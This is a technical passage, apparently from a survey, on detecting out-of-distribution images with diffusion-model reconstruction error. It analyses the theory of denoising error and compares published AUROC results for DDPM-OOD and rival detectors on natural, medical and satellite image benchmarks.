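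The ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN can depend on the version of the score. Graham and colleagues' adaptation of AnoDDPM also ranked them the wrong way round at t = 250, but DDPM-OOD ranked them correctly, with an AUROC of 0.944 in Javid and colleagues' comparison. Part of DDPM-OOD's score comes from LPIPS, which the decomposition does not cover.

### The claim that the OOD error must be larger

*EigenScore* reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the denoising error is guaranteed to be larger, on average, for OOD images than for ID images, whereas this order can reverse for other diffusion-based scores.

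The argument starts from a correct identity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is never negative and is zero only if the two are the same. For the ID and OOD distributions, it equals

∫ [error of g − error of f] σ⁻³ dσ

where both errors are averages over ID images and the integral runs over all noise levels σ. The more the distributions differ, the worse the OOD denoiser g does on ID images compared with the ID denoiser f. Exchanging the roles of the two distributions gives the same result for OOD images, on which g does better than f.

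Both statements compare two denoisers on the same images. A detector has one denoiser and compares its errors on two sets of images. The one-dimensional example, with an ID variance of 1 and an OOD variance of 0.25, shows the difference:

| | Error on ID images | Error on OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| ID denoiser f | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| OOD denoiser g | 0.68 | 0.2 |

Within each column, the denoiser that matches the images has the smaller error, as the identity requires. The detector uses only the top row, where the OOD images have the smaller error. The identity does not constrain how the two errors in that row compare, because it has no term for the difference in difficulty between the two image sets.

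*EigenScore* acknowledges that the identity needs two denoisers while a detector has only one. It therefore relies on the fact that an ideal denoiser's error equals its average posterior variance, meaning the spread of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. From this it infers that the spread must grow on OOD images. But the error equals the spread only when the test images come from the denoiser's training distribution. In the one-dimensional example, the ID denoiser's posterior variance is 0.5 for every input, so it doesn't grow on OOD inputs. The spread may still be a useful signal on real images, but the identity doesn't guarantee it.

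The experiments in the same paper are also evidence against a guarantee that the error is larger for OOD images. Plain MSE had an average AUROC of only 0.652 over twelve dataset pairs. If the error were reliably larger for OOD images by a useful margin, we would expect an AUROC further above the chance level of 0.5.

The idea that theory guarantees larger errors for unfamiliar inputs has persisted. In 2026, Wang and colleagues described reconstruction errors as "theoretically rigorous metrics" for finding unfamiliar actions and states in reinforcement learning. But the decomposition is not specific to images, so unfamiliar actions could also have smaller errors if they varied less than familiar ones.

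### Why trained denoisers also restore unfamiliar images

The derivation above works for any denoiser, not only for f, so a trained network's OOD error is the difficulty of the OOD images plus a mismatch, the average squared distance between the network's output and g's. The size of the mismatch depends on what the network does with images unlike any it was trained on. If it happens to behave like g on OOD images, the mismatch almost disappears, and the gap between OOD and ID error reflects only the difference in difficulty and the network's own shortcomings on ID images.

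Networks seem to have a general method of denoising that does not come entirely from their training images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of denoisers on separate sets of face photographs. With 100 images or fewer in each set, the networks memorised them. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces from the same starting noise. They had no training images in common, so something in the networks themselves must have limited which solution they learned.

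An analysis of the networks' response to small changes in the input shows how they remove noise. They break the noisy image into patterns, keep the strong ones and shrink the weak ones. The patterns are waves that run along the image's outlines and across its smooth regions, so they differ from image to image. Similar waves appeared when the networks were trained on images of discs, where they are unnecessary. An ideal denoiser for the discs would keep only five patterns, one for each way in which the images vary. The network kept those five and also some waves along the disc's edge and in the background, which let extra noise through.

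These findings matter for detection because outlines and smooth regions occur in almost every picture, so a network that handles them in a general way will remove noise from many OOD images quite well. Javid and colleagues make this connection and show that a denoiser trained on celebrity faces gives plausible reconstructions of house numbers at several noise levels. This general approach has limits. When Kadkhodaie's group scrambled the pixels of all the faces in the same way and trained a network on the result, it denoised much less well than one trained on ordinary faces.

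*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) offers a more mechanical explanation. It starts from the denoiser that exactly minimises the training loss, which can only reproduce training images, and adds two restrictions that apply to convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on the input patch around it, and the same rule applies everywhere in the image. The best denoiser under these restrictions compares the patch around a pixel with every patch in the training images, wherever it occurs, and averages the centre pixels of those patches, giving more weight to closer matches. It can therefore assemble new images from pieces of the training images. With one black and one white training image and patches of 3×3 pixels, it can produce a huge number of black-and-white patterns.

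This formula requires no training beyond choosing a patch size at each noise level, yet it closely predicted individual outputs of trained networks. For the better of two network types on each of four datasets, it typically explained 94% to 96% of the variation in the output. For a network that also had attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, it explained 77% on CIFAR-10, compared with 48% for the memorising denoiser. The patch theory therefore only partly explains current diffusion models, which usually include attention.

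The best-fitting patches were large at high noise and less than about five pixels wide at low noise. A denoiser limited to such small patches cannot check whether the parts of an image belong together. Kamb and Ganguli's networks sometimes generated trousers with three legs, as the formula predicted. A detector that relied on low noise levels would probably accept a picture of these trousers, since each small patch looks like ordinary clothing. The patch theory also suggests why the CIFAR-10 vs SVHN pair is harder than its reverse. Photographs of objects contain plenty of the edges and plain surfaces needed to rebuild a house number, but house numbers contain little of the texture needed to rebuild a frog.

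Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, tested the formula on restoring given images, which is closer to what a detector does than generating new ones. They added noise to images and compared the formula's output with that of three types of trained network. The typical difference was at most about 6% of the range of pixel values. The patch-based denoiser also reconstructed images well, unlike the memorising one. The agreement was best for patches that are common in the training set, so it is less certain that the formula predicts what networks do with very unusual patches.

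They also prove that the patch-based denoiser is in general not the posterior mean for any distribution of images. A network that behaves like this denoiser is therefore not an ideal denoiser for the ID data or any other data, so the two-term decomposition can only be approximate when trained networks replace ideal ones.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, question the assumption that networks depart from the memorising denoiser everywhere. A noisy version of a training image almost always lies in a thin shell around that image, whose radius is set by the amount of noise. Inside these shells, large networks trained on ImageNet photographs came close to the memorising denoiser. When the researchers added noise to a training image and ran the diffusion chain in reverse, they recovered the same image over most of the range of noise levels. Outside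 the shells, larger networks departed further from the memorising denoiser than smaller ones did.

New ID images also fall outside the shells, at least at low noise. Suppose a new 32×32 image differs from its nearest training image by 0.3 in a typical colour value. At t = 100, its noisy version lies about a third farther from that training image than the shell does, and the shell's thickness is only one or two percent of its radius. The network must extrapolate for this image as it does for an OOD image, so held-out images are a better reference for calibration than training images. The training loss also does not directly control the errors that the detector compares, because both kinds of test image lie where the network received almost no training.

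## Detection results on natural, medical and satellite images

DDPM-OOD separates some pairs of datasets almost perfectly and does no better than chance on others. It works best when the ID images are all of one narrow kind, such as faces or chest X-rays, and worst when they are varied. Published scores for the method also differ by as much as 0.59 for a single pair of datasets.

### The original benchmark

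Graham and colleagues trained one model on each of four ID datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN. They tested the Fashion-MNIST model on MNIST, and each of the three colour models on the other two colour datasets. They also tested every model on two copies of its own dataset, one flipped top to bottom and the other left to right, which makes 15 dataset pairs.

They ran the rival methods on the same pairs. The strongest was Density-of-States Estimation (DoSE), one of the corrections to likelihood. The table compares DoSE with diffusion reconstruction on the seven pairs that don't involve flipping.

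| Pair | DDPM-OOD | DoSE |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.685 | 0.546 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.849 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.999 |

DDPM-OOD had the higher AUROC on 13 of the 15 pairs. The exceptions were Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST and SVHN vs CelebA, where it was behind by 0.007 and 0.003. Its average AUROC over the seven pairs in the table was 0.945, compared with 0.903 for DoSE.

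DDPM-OOD performs poorly on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, with a result of 0.685. All three autoencoders in the comparison did better. If ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the builder accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector would catch only about 17% of the faces. Under the same assumptions, the result of 0.979 for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN means it would catch about 89% of the house numbers.

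### Flipped images

Flipping an image changes its layout but not its colours, contrast or texture. A flipped dataset is also exactly as hard to denoise as the original, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution after flipping. The difficulty term in the error decomposition is therefore zero, and any difference in average pixel error must come from the mismatch. This makes flips a clean test of whether the model has learned the layout of its images.

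| ID data | Flipped top to bottom | Flipped left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.886 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.632 | 0.505 |
| CelebA | 0.933 | 0.503 |
| SVHN | 0.582 | 0.616 |

DDPM-OOD detects upside-down faces well but does not detect mirrored faces. Missing the mirrored faces is hardly a fault, since a mirrored face looks like another face, and the same is true of most objects in CIFAR-10. Clothes and digits are less symmetrical. Most shoes in Fashion-MNIST point the same way, and a mirrored 2 is not a digit, so mirrored images of clothes and digits were easier to detect, though still hard.

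The low score for upside-down house numbers may have a similar explanation, since 0, 3 and 8 hardly change when flipped top to bottom. Too much noise also seems to have lowered the two SVHN scores, which rose to 0.636 and 0.671 when Graham and colleagues used only timesteps up to 400. DoSE did worse on all eight flip tests and exceeded 0.6 on only two.

### A larger comparison in 2026

In 2026, Javid and colleagues compared 13 detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. Each dataset served as ID data against the other three, giving 12 pairs. These are the scores for DDPM-OOD, with the OOD datasets across the top.

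| ID data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | CelebA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.963 | 0.972 | – | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| CelebA | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.992 | – | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.618 | 0.944 | 0.642 | 0.735 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.462 | – | 0.870 | 0.496 | 0.609 |

DDPM-OOD came third with an overall average of 0.817. DUO, which adds a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are to small changes in the input, came first with 0.897. *EigenScore*'s method came second with 0.838. None of the likelihood-based methods averaged more than 0.701.

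DDPM-OOD's average in the 2026 comparison is well below its 0.945 in the original benchmark, mainly because the later comparison includes harder pairs. On the six pairs that appear in both, it averaged 0.940 in the original tests and 0.910 in the later ones.

Those later scores match, to three decimal places, the 12 that *EigenScore* published for DDPM-OOD in October 2025, and Shirin Shoushtari is an author of both papers. The two tables almost certainly report one set of measurements, so the later scores are not a second replication.

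The average score for *EigenScore*'s own method fell from 0.869 in the first paper to 0.838 in the second. In the first paper, its developers chose the noise levels separately for each pair of datasets, using 500 ID and 500 OOD validation images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, for example, they used only t = 150 against SVHN and only t = 100 against CelebA. Someone building a detector can't do this without knowing what the OOD images will look like. Javid and colleagues ran their near-OOD baselines in the default configuration and probably did the same here, which would explain the lower average. The largest drop was on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, from 0.700 to 0.427. The lower average cuts the method's lead over DDPM-OOD from 0.052 to 0.021.

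### Varied ID data

In the table above, the choice of ID dataset affects AUROC more than how different the OOD images look to a person. The CelebA model separates faces from small photographs of objects, which look very different, with an AUROC of 0.928. When the ID and OOD datasets are swapped, the CIFAR-100 model scores 0.496. This fits the argument about difficulty, since aligned faces vary in fewer ways than photographs of 100 kinds of object.

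The two CIFAR datasets show a milder version of this asymmetry. DDPM-OOD had an AUROC of 0.618 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 0.462 with CIFAR-100. With 500 test images from each dataset, the margin of error is about 0.035, so the second score is only just distinguishable from chance. Even the first is of little practical use, because under the same assumptions as before, it corresponds to catching about 11% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

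Javid and colleagues also used TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, as near-OOD data. DDPM-OOD scored 0.570 on it when CIFAR-10 was the ID data and 0.457 when CIFAR-100 was. DDPM-OOD averaged 0.527 over the four near-OOD pairs, compared with 0.835 for DUO.

DDPM-OOD had its worst result with the most varied ID data, ImageNet photographs at 64×64 pixels. Its AUROC was 0.570 against pictures of textures and 0.208, far below chance, against SVHN. LMD, another diffusion-based detector, by Liu and colleagues, blanks out parts of the image and has the model fill them in. With the same ID data, it reached 0.901 against SVHN but only 0.486 against textures.

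### Why published scores disagree

Three papers report different scores for DDPM-OOD on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN: 0.979, 0.390 and 0.944. The table shows all six dataset pairs that the three papers have in common. Only *EigenScore*'s numbers reappear in the 2026 comparison.

| Pair | Graham and colleagues | Heng and colleagues | *EigenScore* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.979 | 0.390 | 0.944 |
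| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.685 | 0.659 | 0.642 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.795 | 0.922 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 1.000 | 0.636 | 0.992 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.940 | 0.736 | 0.910 |

The third column is close to the first. The second is much lower on three pairs and similar on the others. Chance variation between test images is far too small to explain those three drops, since an AUROC near 0.94 has a margin of error of about 0.015 with 500 in-distribution and 500 out-of-distribution images.

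The number of noise levels is also an unlikely cause. Heng and colleagues probably used the version with seven starting points, which still scored 0.966 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN in the original tests. Graham and colleagues tried many reduced versions, some with only two starting points, and none scored below 0.890 on this pair.

The distance is a more promising explanation. The original method combines MSE with LPIPS. With MSE alone, it scored 0.402 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, close to the re-implementation's 0.390. Over the six pairs, the scores from Heng and colleagues differ on average by 0.05 from the MSE-only scores and by 0.20 from the full method's scores, so they may have run DDPM-OOD without LPIPS. But they describe it as a method that evaluates perceptual quality, which suggests they used LPIPS. Their experimental details don't name the distance.

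The networks differed as well. Graham and colleagues trained theirs with a linear noise schedule. *EigenScore* ran the official DDPM-OOD code on networks trained with EDM, a later diffusion framework. Heng and colleagues used official code and published networks "where possible" and trained the rest, but did not say which network they used for DDPM-OOD. The published details are not enough to separate the effect of the network from that of the distance. That would require rerunning the method on one network and reporting the two distances separately.

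Scores for the rival methods vary just as much. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, DoSE has an AUROC of 0.546 in the original DDPM-OOD paper, 0.995 in the table of Heng and colleagues, and 0.456 in *EigenScore*. Over the six shared pairs, the DoSE scores that Heng and colleagues list average 0.976, higher than DDPM-OOD's original 0.940. DDPM-OOD's win on 13 of 15 pairs therefore depends on how well Graham's group reproduced DoSE.

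The rankings also change between tables, with LMD ahead of DDPM-OOD in one (0.865 against 0.746) and behind it in the other (0.771 against 0.817). The two tables use partly different dataset pairs, but even on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, which both include, LMD's score differs by 0.17. A small lead in a single table is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

### The resizing artefact

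Some detectors score well because of how the researchers resized the images. Heng and colleagues found this while testing DiffPath, their detector, which uses one diffusion model for every dataset. One of their models accepts only 64×64-pixel images. CIFAR-10 images are 32×32 and must be enlarged, which blurs them, while CelebA photographs are larger and must be shrunk, which doesn't. A detector can then tell the two datasets apart by blur alone.

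To remove the difference, Heng and colleagues shrink the larger images to the size of the smaller ones and then enlarge both. In the example, they shrink the CelebA images to 32×32 pixels before enlarging both datasets to 64×64, so that all the images are equally blurred.

| Pair | Unequal resizing | Equal resizing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
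| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Average over all 12 pairs | 0.942 | 0.850 |

The apparently perfect detection on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA was entirely due to blur. Scores stayed the same for the four pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, because all three datasets have 32×32 images. The correction lowered DiffPath's average by 0.092, more than the gap between first and third place in the 2026 comparison.

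The same problem should affect reconstruction error, because blurring removes fine detail, which makes an image easier to denoise and lowers its error. Detection looks better than it is if resizing blurs only the ID images, and worse if it blurs only the OOD images. Blurring of the OOD images may have contributed to DDPM-OOD's score of 0.208 on ImageNet vs SVHN, because the usual 32×32 version of SVHN has to be enlarged to fit a 64×64 model. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since house numbers are easy to denoise even at their original size.

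Resizing may also affect the near-OOD results from 2026. DiffPath scored 0.993 there on CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet but only 0.554 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. The researchers had to shrink TinyImageNet's 64×64 images, while both CIFAR datasets were already the right size. In their own tests of DiffPath, Heng and colleagues reported an average of 0.607 against the same two OOD datasets and 0.580 on CIFAR-100, which implies about 0.63 on TinyImageNet. The two papers used different diffusion models, so the comparison doesn't prove that resizing caused the near-perfect score, but it is a reason to distrust that score.

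### Medical images

For medical images, Graham and colleagues used MedNIST, which has six classes with 10,000 images each: abdomen CT, chest CT, head CT, breast MRI, chest X-ray and hand X-ray. They trained a model on each class and treated the other five together as OOD. The table summarises the six results for each method at the original size of 64×64 pixels.

| Method | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC | ID class with the lowest |
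|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.998 | 0.993 | Chest CT |
| Autoencoder with an added distance between bottleneck codes | 0.971 | 0.936 | Head CT |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.951 | 0.895 | Hand X-ray |
| Adapted AnoDDPM (t = 250 only) | 0.945 | 0.877 | Head CT |
| DoSE | 0.940 | 0.765 | Chest X-ray |
| Likelihood | 0.855 | 0.549 | Chest X-ray |

DDPM-OOD performed more consistently here than DoSE or the adapted AnoDDPM. DoSE scored slightly higher on abdomen and head CT (0.999 on both, against 0.997 for DDPM-OOD) but much lower on the two X-ray classes. The adapted AnoDDPM fell to 0.884 on breast MRI, where DDPM-OOD scored 1.000.

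The researchers repeated the experiment with the images enlarged to 128×128 pixels, and the lowest score for DDPM-OOD was 0.995. Enlarging the images added no detail, however, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform on scans that are sharp at that size.

The high scores need to be judged in light of how easy the task is, since a hand X-ray and a head CT differ in outline, background, contrast and texture across the whole image. Even the plain autoencoder, which failed badly on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, scored at least 0.895 on every class. MedNIST also combines images from several public collections, so the classes may differ in processing as well as anatomy, and a detector could benefit from these differences, as DiffPath did from blur.

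A small fault in a scan of the right organ is much harder to detect than a scan of the wrong organ, because averaging over the whole image dilutes it. Suppose a tumour covers 1% of the pixels and the squared error there is ten times the normal level. The image's mean error then rises by only 9%. If the error of healthy scans has a standard deviation of 25% of its mean, the tumour raises the standardised error by 0.36, and with normally distributed scores the AUROC is about 0.60. A scan of the wrong organ that doubles the error everywhere raises the standardised error by 4, giving an AUROC of about 0.998.

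These numbers are invented, but tests within one organ do give lower scores. In the study of fetal brain ultrasound that compared types of noise, the best AnoDDPM setting reached 0.708. High scores on MedNIST are therefore good evidence that DDPM-OOD can detect a scan sent to the wrong program, like the chest X-ray in the brain tumour detector, but they provide little evidence about whether it would detect disease, slight patient movement or a badly set scanner.

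### Three-dimensional scans

Hospitals often work with three-dimensional scans, which are too large for the standard method. A 128×128×128 scan has about 2.1 million values, nearly 700 times as many as a 32×32 colour image, and DDPM-OOD would have to run all of them through the denoiser hundreds or thousands of times.

Graham, Pinaya and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with latent diffusion. An autoencoder compresses the scan, the diffusion model adds and removes noise in the compressed version, and the decoder turns the result back into a scan. If the autoencoder shortened each side by a factor of four, for example, the diffusion model would work on a grid with 64 times fewer points.

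Latent diffusion performed better on near-OOD and far-OOD data than an earlier method for three-dimensional scans, and the difference was statistically significant. The earlier method also compresses the scan but then applies a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Latent diffusion's memory use grew more slowly with the size of the scan.

If the autoencoder discards an unusual feature during compression, the diffusion model cannot detect it, so detection could depend on the size of the bottleneck, an old problem with autoencoders. Graham, Pinaya and colleagues found their method less sensitive than the transformer to the choice of compressed representation. It also gave better maps of where the anomalies lie in the scan. Such maps help with small faults because they keep the error at each point instead of averaging it.

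### Satellite images

Le Bellier and Audebert tested ODEED, their detector that adds no random noise, on SpaceNet 8, a collection of satellite images of places hit by floods. In one test, the OOD images come from a different region than the ID images. Two other tests are harder. In one, the detector has to tell images taken after the flood from images taken before it, and in the other, flooded areas from areas that stayed dry.

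The flood tests are closer to detecting a fault in a scan than to telling organs apart, because roads, roofs and fields look much the same before and after, and water may cover only part of the image. In the before-and-after test, two satellite images of one place can also differ in season, sunlight and viewing angle, and a detector may respond to those differences even where there is no flooding. Comparing flooded with dry areas after the event is a better test of whether the detector responds to the flood, since both kinds of image come from the same period.

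ODEED needed a different distance for each of the two flood tests. With LPIPS, its reconstruction errors were larger for images taken after the flood than for those taken before. With MSE, it could identify the flooded areas among the images taken afterwards. Someone building a detector with only pre-flood images cannot tell which distance will suit the change that occurs.

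## Replacing or supplementing the pixel error

Pixel MSE alone is a weak way to compare an image with its reconstruction. DDPM-OOD's score combines MSE with LPIPS, and much of its accuracy comes from LPIPS. Most later detectors either compare images using learned features or measure something other than reconstruction error.

### MSE and LPIPS in DDPM-OOD

Graham and colleagues ran DDPM-OOD with each distance on its own. The table also includes their adaptation of AnoDDPM, which uses MSE at t = 250 only.

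| Pair | MSE, one level | MSE, 100 levels | LPIPS, 100 levels | Both, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.602 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.802 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.673 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
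| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.942 | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| Average over all 15 pairs | 0.668 | 0.717 | 0.748 | 0.795 |

Going from one noise level to 100 raises the average AUROC by 0.049, and adding LPIPS raises it by another 0.078. LPIPS therefore seems to contribute more than the extra noise levels, although the experiment did not test LPIPS with only one noise level.

The two distances fail on different pairs. MSE ranks CIFAR-10 and SVHN the wrong way round, while LPIPS does no better than chance on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA and is weaker than MSE when SVHN is the ID data. Averaging them is a safe choice when the OOD images are not known in advance. The average beats both distances on nine of the 15 pairs and is never more than 0.018 below the better one.

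To compute LPIPS, the detector passes the image and its reconstruction through AlexNet, an image classifier, and compares the activations in several layers. It first rescales the activations to a standard length, so LPIPS depends more on which patterns are present than on how strong they are. MSE depends heavily on contrast. Halving the contrast of both images cuts the MSE to a quarter. A plain, low-contrast house number can therefore have a small MSE even if the model gets its texture wrong, and LPIPS is more likely to detect the error.

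LPIPS also brings in outside information, because AlexNet learned its features from labelled ImageNet photographs. DDPM-OOD therefore depends indirectly on labels, even though it needs none for the ID images.

### Hiding parts of the image instead of adding noise

LMD ("Lift, Map, Detect") tests whether the model can fill in missing parts of an image. Liu and colleagues compute its score as follows.

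1. Divide the image into an 8×8 grid and remove every other square, as on a chessboard. In a 32×32 image, each square is 4×4 pixels.
2. Fill the gaps with the ID-trained diffusion model. The model starts from pure noise and denoises it step by step. After each step, the detector overwrites the visible squares with the original pixels, noised to the current level. In the final image, the visible squares are exact copies of the original and only the gaps contain the model's guesses.
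3. Measure the LPIPS distance between the filled-in image and the original.
4. Repeat this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and take the median distance.

The mask is another kind of bottleneck, and its best size also depends on the data. On MNIST vs KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), a 4×4 grid had an AUROC of 0.923, an 8×8 grid 0.984 and a 16×16 grid 0.997. Hiding one square in the centre of the image reduced the AUROC to 0.479, probably because too little of a digit was left for the model to restore even ID images. The choice of mask mattered much less on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, where every mask scored at least 0.978.

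Changing the distance had a far larger effect. Liu and colleagues compared LPIPS with MSE, SSIM and the SimCLRv2 distance. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small windows in the two images. The SimCLRv2 distance compares features from a network trained on unlabeled images.

| Pair | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.155 | 0.329 | 0.992 | 0.970 |
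| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.624 | 0.607 | 0.713 |
| KMNIST vs MNIST | 0.835 | 0.922 | 0.978 | 0.920 |

On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, both distances that use learned features work well, but the two that compare pixels directly, MSE and SSIM, rank the images in the wrong order. SSIM partly adjusts for differences in contrast, so contrast can't fully explain why MSE fails.

Liu and colleagues also kept LPIPS and replaced the masks with ordinary noise at t = 500. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN dropped only from 0.992 to 0.976. Graham and colleagues had obtained 0.510 on the same pair with MSE at the same noise level. The two studies used different models, but this is further evidence that the choice of distance matters more than how the detector damages the image. The masks did help on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, where the AUROC was 0.992 with masks and 0.941 with noise.

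Learned features can also separate ID from OOD images without any reconstruction. One of the baselines fits a normal distribution to the pretrained features of the ID images and scores a test image by its distance from the centre. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 was 0.806, higher than LMD with any of the four distances, but with the two datasets swapped it was 0.543, below LMD's 0.568. Evaluations of a detector that combines a diffusion model with pretrained features should therefore include the features alone as a baseline.

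### Correcting for the background

A perceptual distance covers the whole image, so changes in a large background can hide a change in the object. Choi, Lee and colleagues proposed Projection Regret in 2023 to correct for this. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model trained on ID images tends to turn an OOD image into an ID image with a similar background.

Let P(x) be the image that the model returns after noising and denoising x, and let d be a perceptual distance. The detector applies P twice and computes

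d(x, P(x)) − d(P(x), P(P(x)))

averaged over random noise. If x is an OOD image, the first distance includes both the replacement of the object and incidental changes to the background. P(x) already looks like an ID image, so the second distance should consist mostly of incidental changes. Subtracting it leaves the part due to the object.

In an invented example, an ID image with a cluttered background has distances of 0.30 and 0.29, so its score is 0.01. An OOD image with a plain background has distances of 0.20 and 0.08, so its score is 0.12. The ordinary reconstruction distance would have ranked the ID image as more likely to be OOD.

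The correction can be seen as an estimate of how hard this image is to restore. DDPM-OOD's calibration subtracts the same ID average from every image, which doesn't help when the OOD images are easier to denoise than the ID images. Projection Regret instead takes an image with a similar background as its reference. It still works only if the model noticeably changes OOD images. If P returns a house number almost unchanged, both distances are small and the score is close to zero.

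### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

A detector can also run the whole diffusion process on features. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) passes each image through EfficientNet-b4, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. It averages each feature map from five stages of the network and joins the averages into a list of 720 numbers. A small diffusion model learns to remove noise from the lists from ID images. The OOD score is the difference between an image's original and reconstructed lists.

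With CIFAR-10 as ID data and seven OOD datasets, Yang and colleagues obtained these averages.

| Method | Average AUROC | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion on pixels (DDPM-OOD) | 0.782 | 11 |
| Autoencoder on features | 0.812 | 1,224 |
| Diffusion on features, MSE | 0.988 | 999 |
| Diffusion on features, cosine similarity | 0.997 | 999 |

The feature model is fast because it works on 720 numbers instead of 3,072 and uses simple layers without convolutions. It worked best with little noise, at about t = 3 to 10 on a scale of 100, and detection got worse as the noise increased.

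Yang and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to leaving out pixel details that have little to do with an image's content. The comparison with pixel diffusion doesn't establish this, because the feature model both works in a different space and uses an encoder trained on over a million labelled photographs. Testing an encoder trained only on the ID images would separate the two effects.

However, diffusion evidently improves detection beyond what the pretrained features achieve without it, at least on these datasets. An autoencoder applied to the same features averaged 0.812, and with CelebA as ID data it averaged 0.417, compared with almost 1.000 for diffusion. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, a detector that measured the distance to the nearest ID images averaged 0.624, while feature diffusion with cosine similarity averaged 0.972.

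These tests included no near-OOD dataset, such as CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. Some of the scores may also reflect image quality. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the MSE version scored 1.000 against photographs of textures and places, but only 0.754 and 0.720 against two sets of small, resized scenes. The texture and place photographs are originally much larger than CIFAR images, so the resizing artefact that Heng and colleagues found in their own detector may have contributed to the higher scores.

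The choice of distance matters even in feature space. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the average was 0.864 with MSE and 0.972 with cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the features. Yang and colleagues also tried scoring each image by how much its MSE had fallen during training, which raised the MSE average from 0.864 to 0.892. Like Projection Regret, this score compares an image's error with a reference for the same image, here the error of a barely trained network.

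### Measuring the denoiser's uncertainty

*EigenScore* describes a detector that adds noise to an image and then does not use the original again. It estimates how much the clean ID images that could have produced the noisy image vary, on the assumption that they vary more when the input is OOD.

It can do this with an ordinary denoiser because of an identity due to Miyasawa. In the earlier notation, where the noisy image is xₜ = αx + βε and f is the ideal ID denoiser,

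covariance of the possible clean images = (β²/α) · ∂f/∂xₜ

The derivative ∂f/∂xₜ is a matrix that gives how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. The identity follows from differentiating the weighted average f(xₜ). A small change in xₜ increases the weight of the clean images in the direction of the change. The more the possible clean images differ from each other, the more this shift in weight changes the average.

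For a 32×32 colour image, the full matrix has about 9.4 million entries. The detector therefore estimates only its largest eigenvalues, which are the variances along the directions in which the clean images differ most. It nudges the noisy image slightly in some direction v and then in the opposite direction, and computes

(f(xₜ + cv) − f(xₜ − cv)) / 2c

where c is a small number. The result points more strongly towards the direction of greatest variance than v did, so the detector uses it as the next v and repeats the process. After a few rounds, the length of the result gives the eigenvalue. The standard version sums the three largest eigenvalues, averages the sum over 20 noise samples at each of five levels from t = 100 to 300, and standardises and adds the five results.

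The parallel-sheets example shows when this works better than reconstruction error. One coordinate of each ID image is −1 or 1, and signal and noise have equal weight. The table gives results for that coordinate, averaged over the noise.

| Image | Squared error | Variance of the possible clean images |
|---|---|---|
| ID image, at −1 or 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| OOD image midway between the sheets, at 0 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
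| OOD image far outside the sheets, at 3 | 4.1 | 0.05 |

The midway image has a smaller error than an ID image, but a larger variance because the denoiser can't determine which sheet it came from. Javid and colleagues prove that the variance ranks these images correctly at every noise level. The denoiser assigns the image at 3 to the sheet at 1 with high confidence, so the variance is tiny and only the error shows that the image is OOD. A detector that uses only one of these quantities will miss one of the two images.

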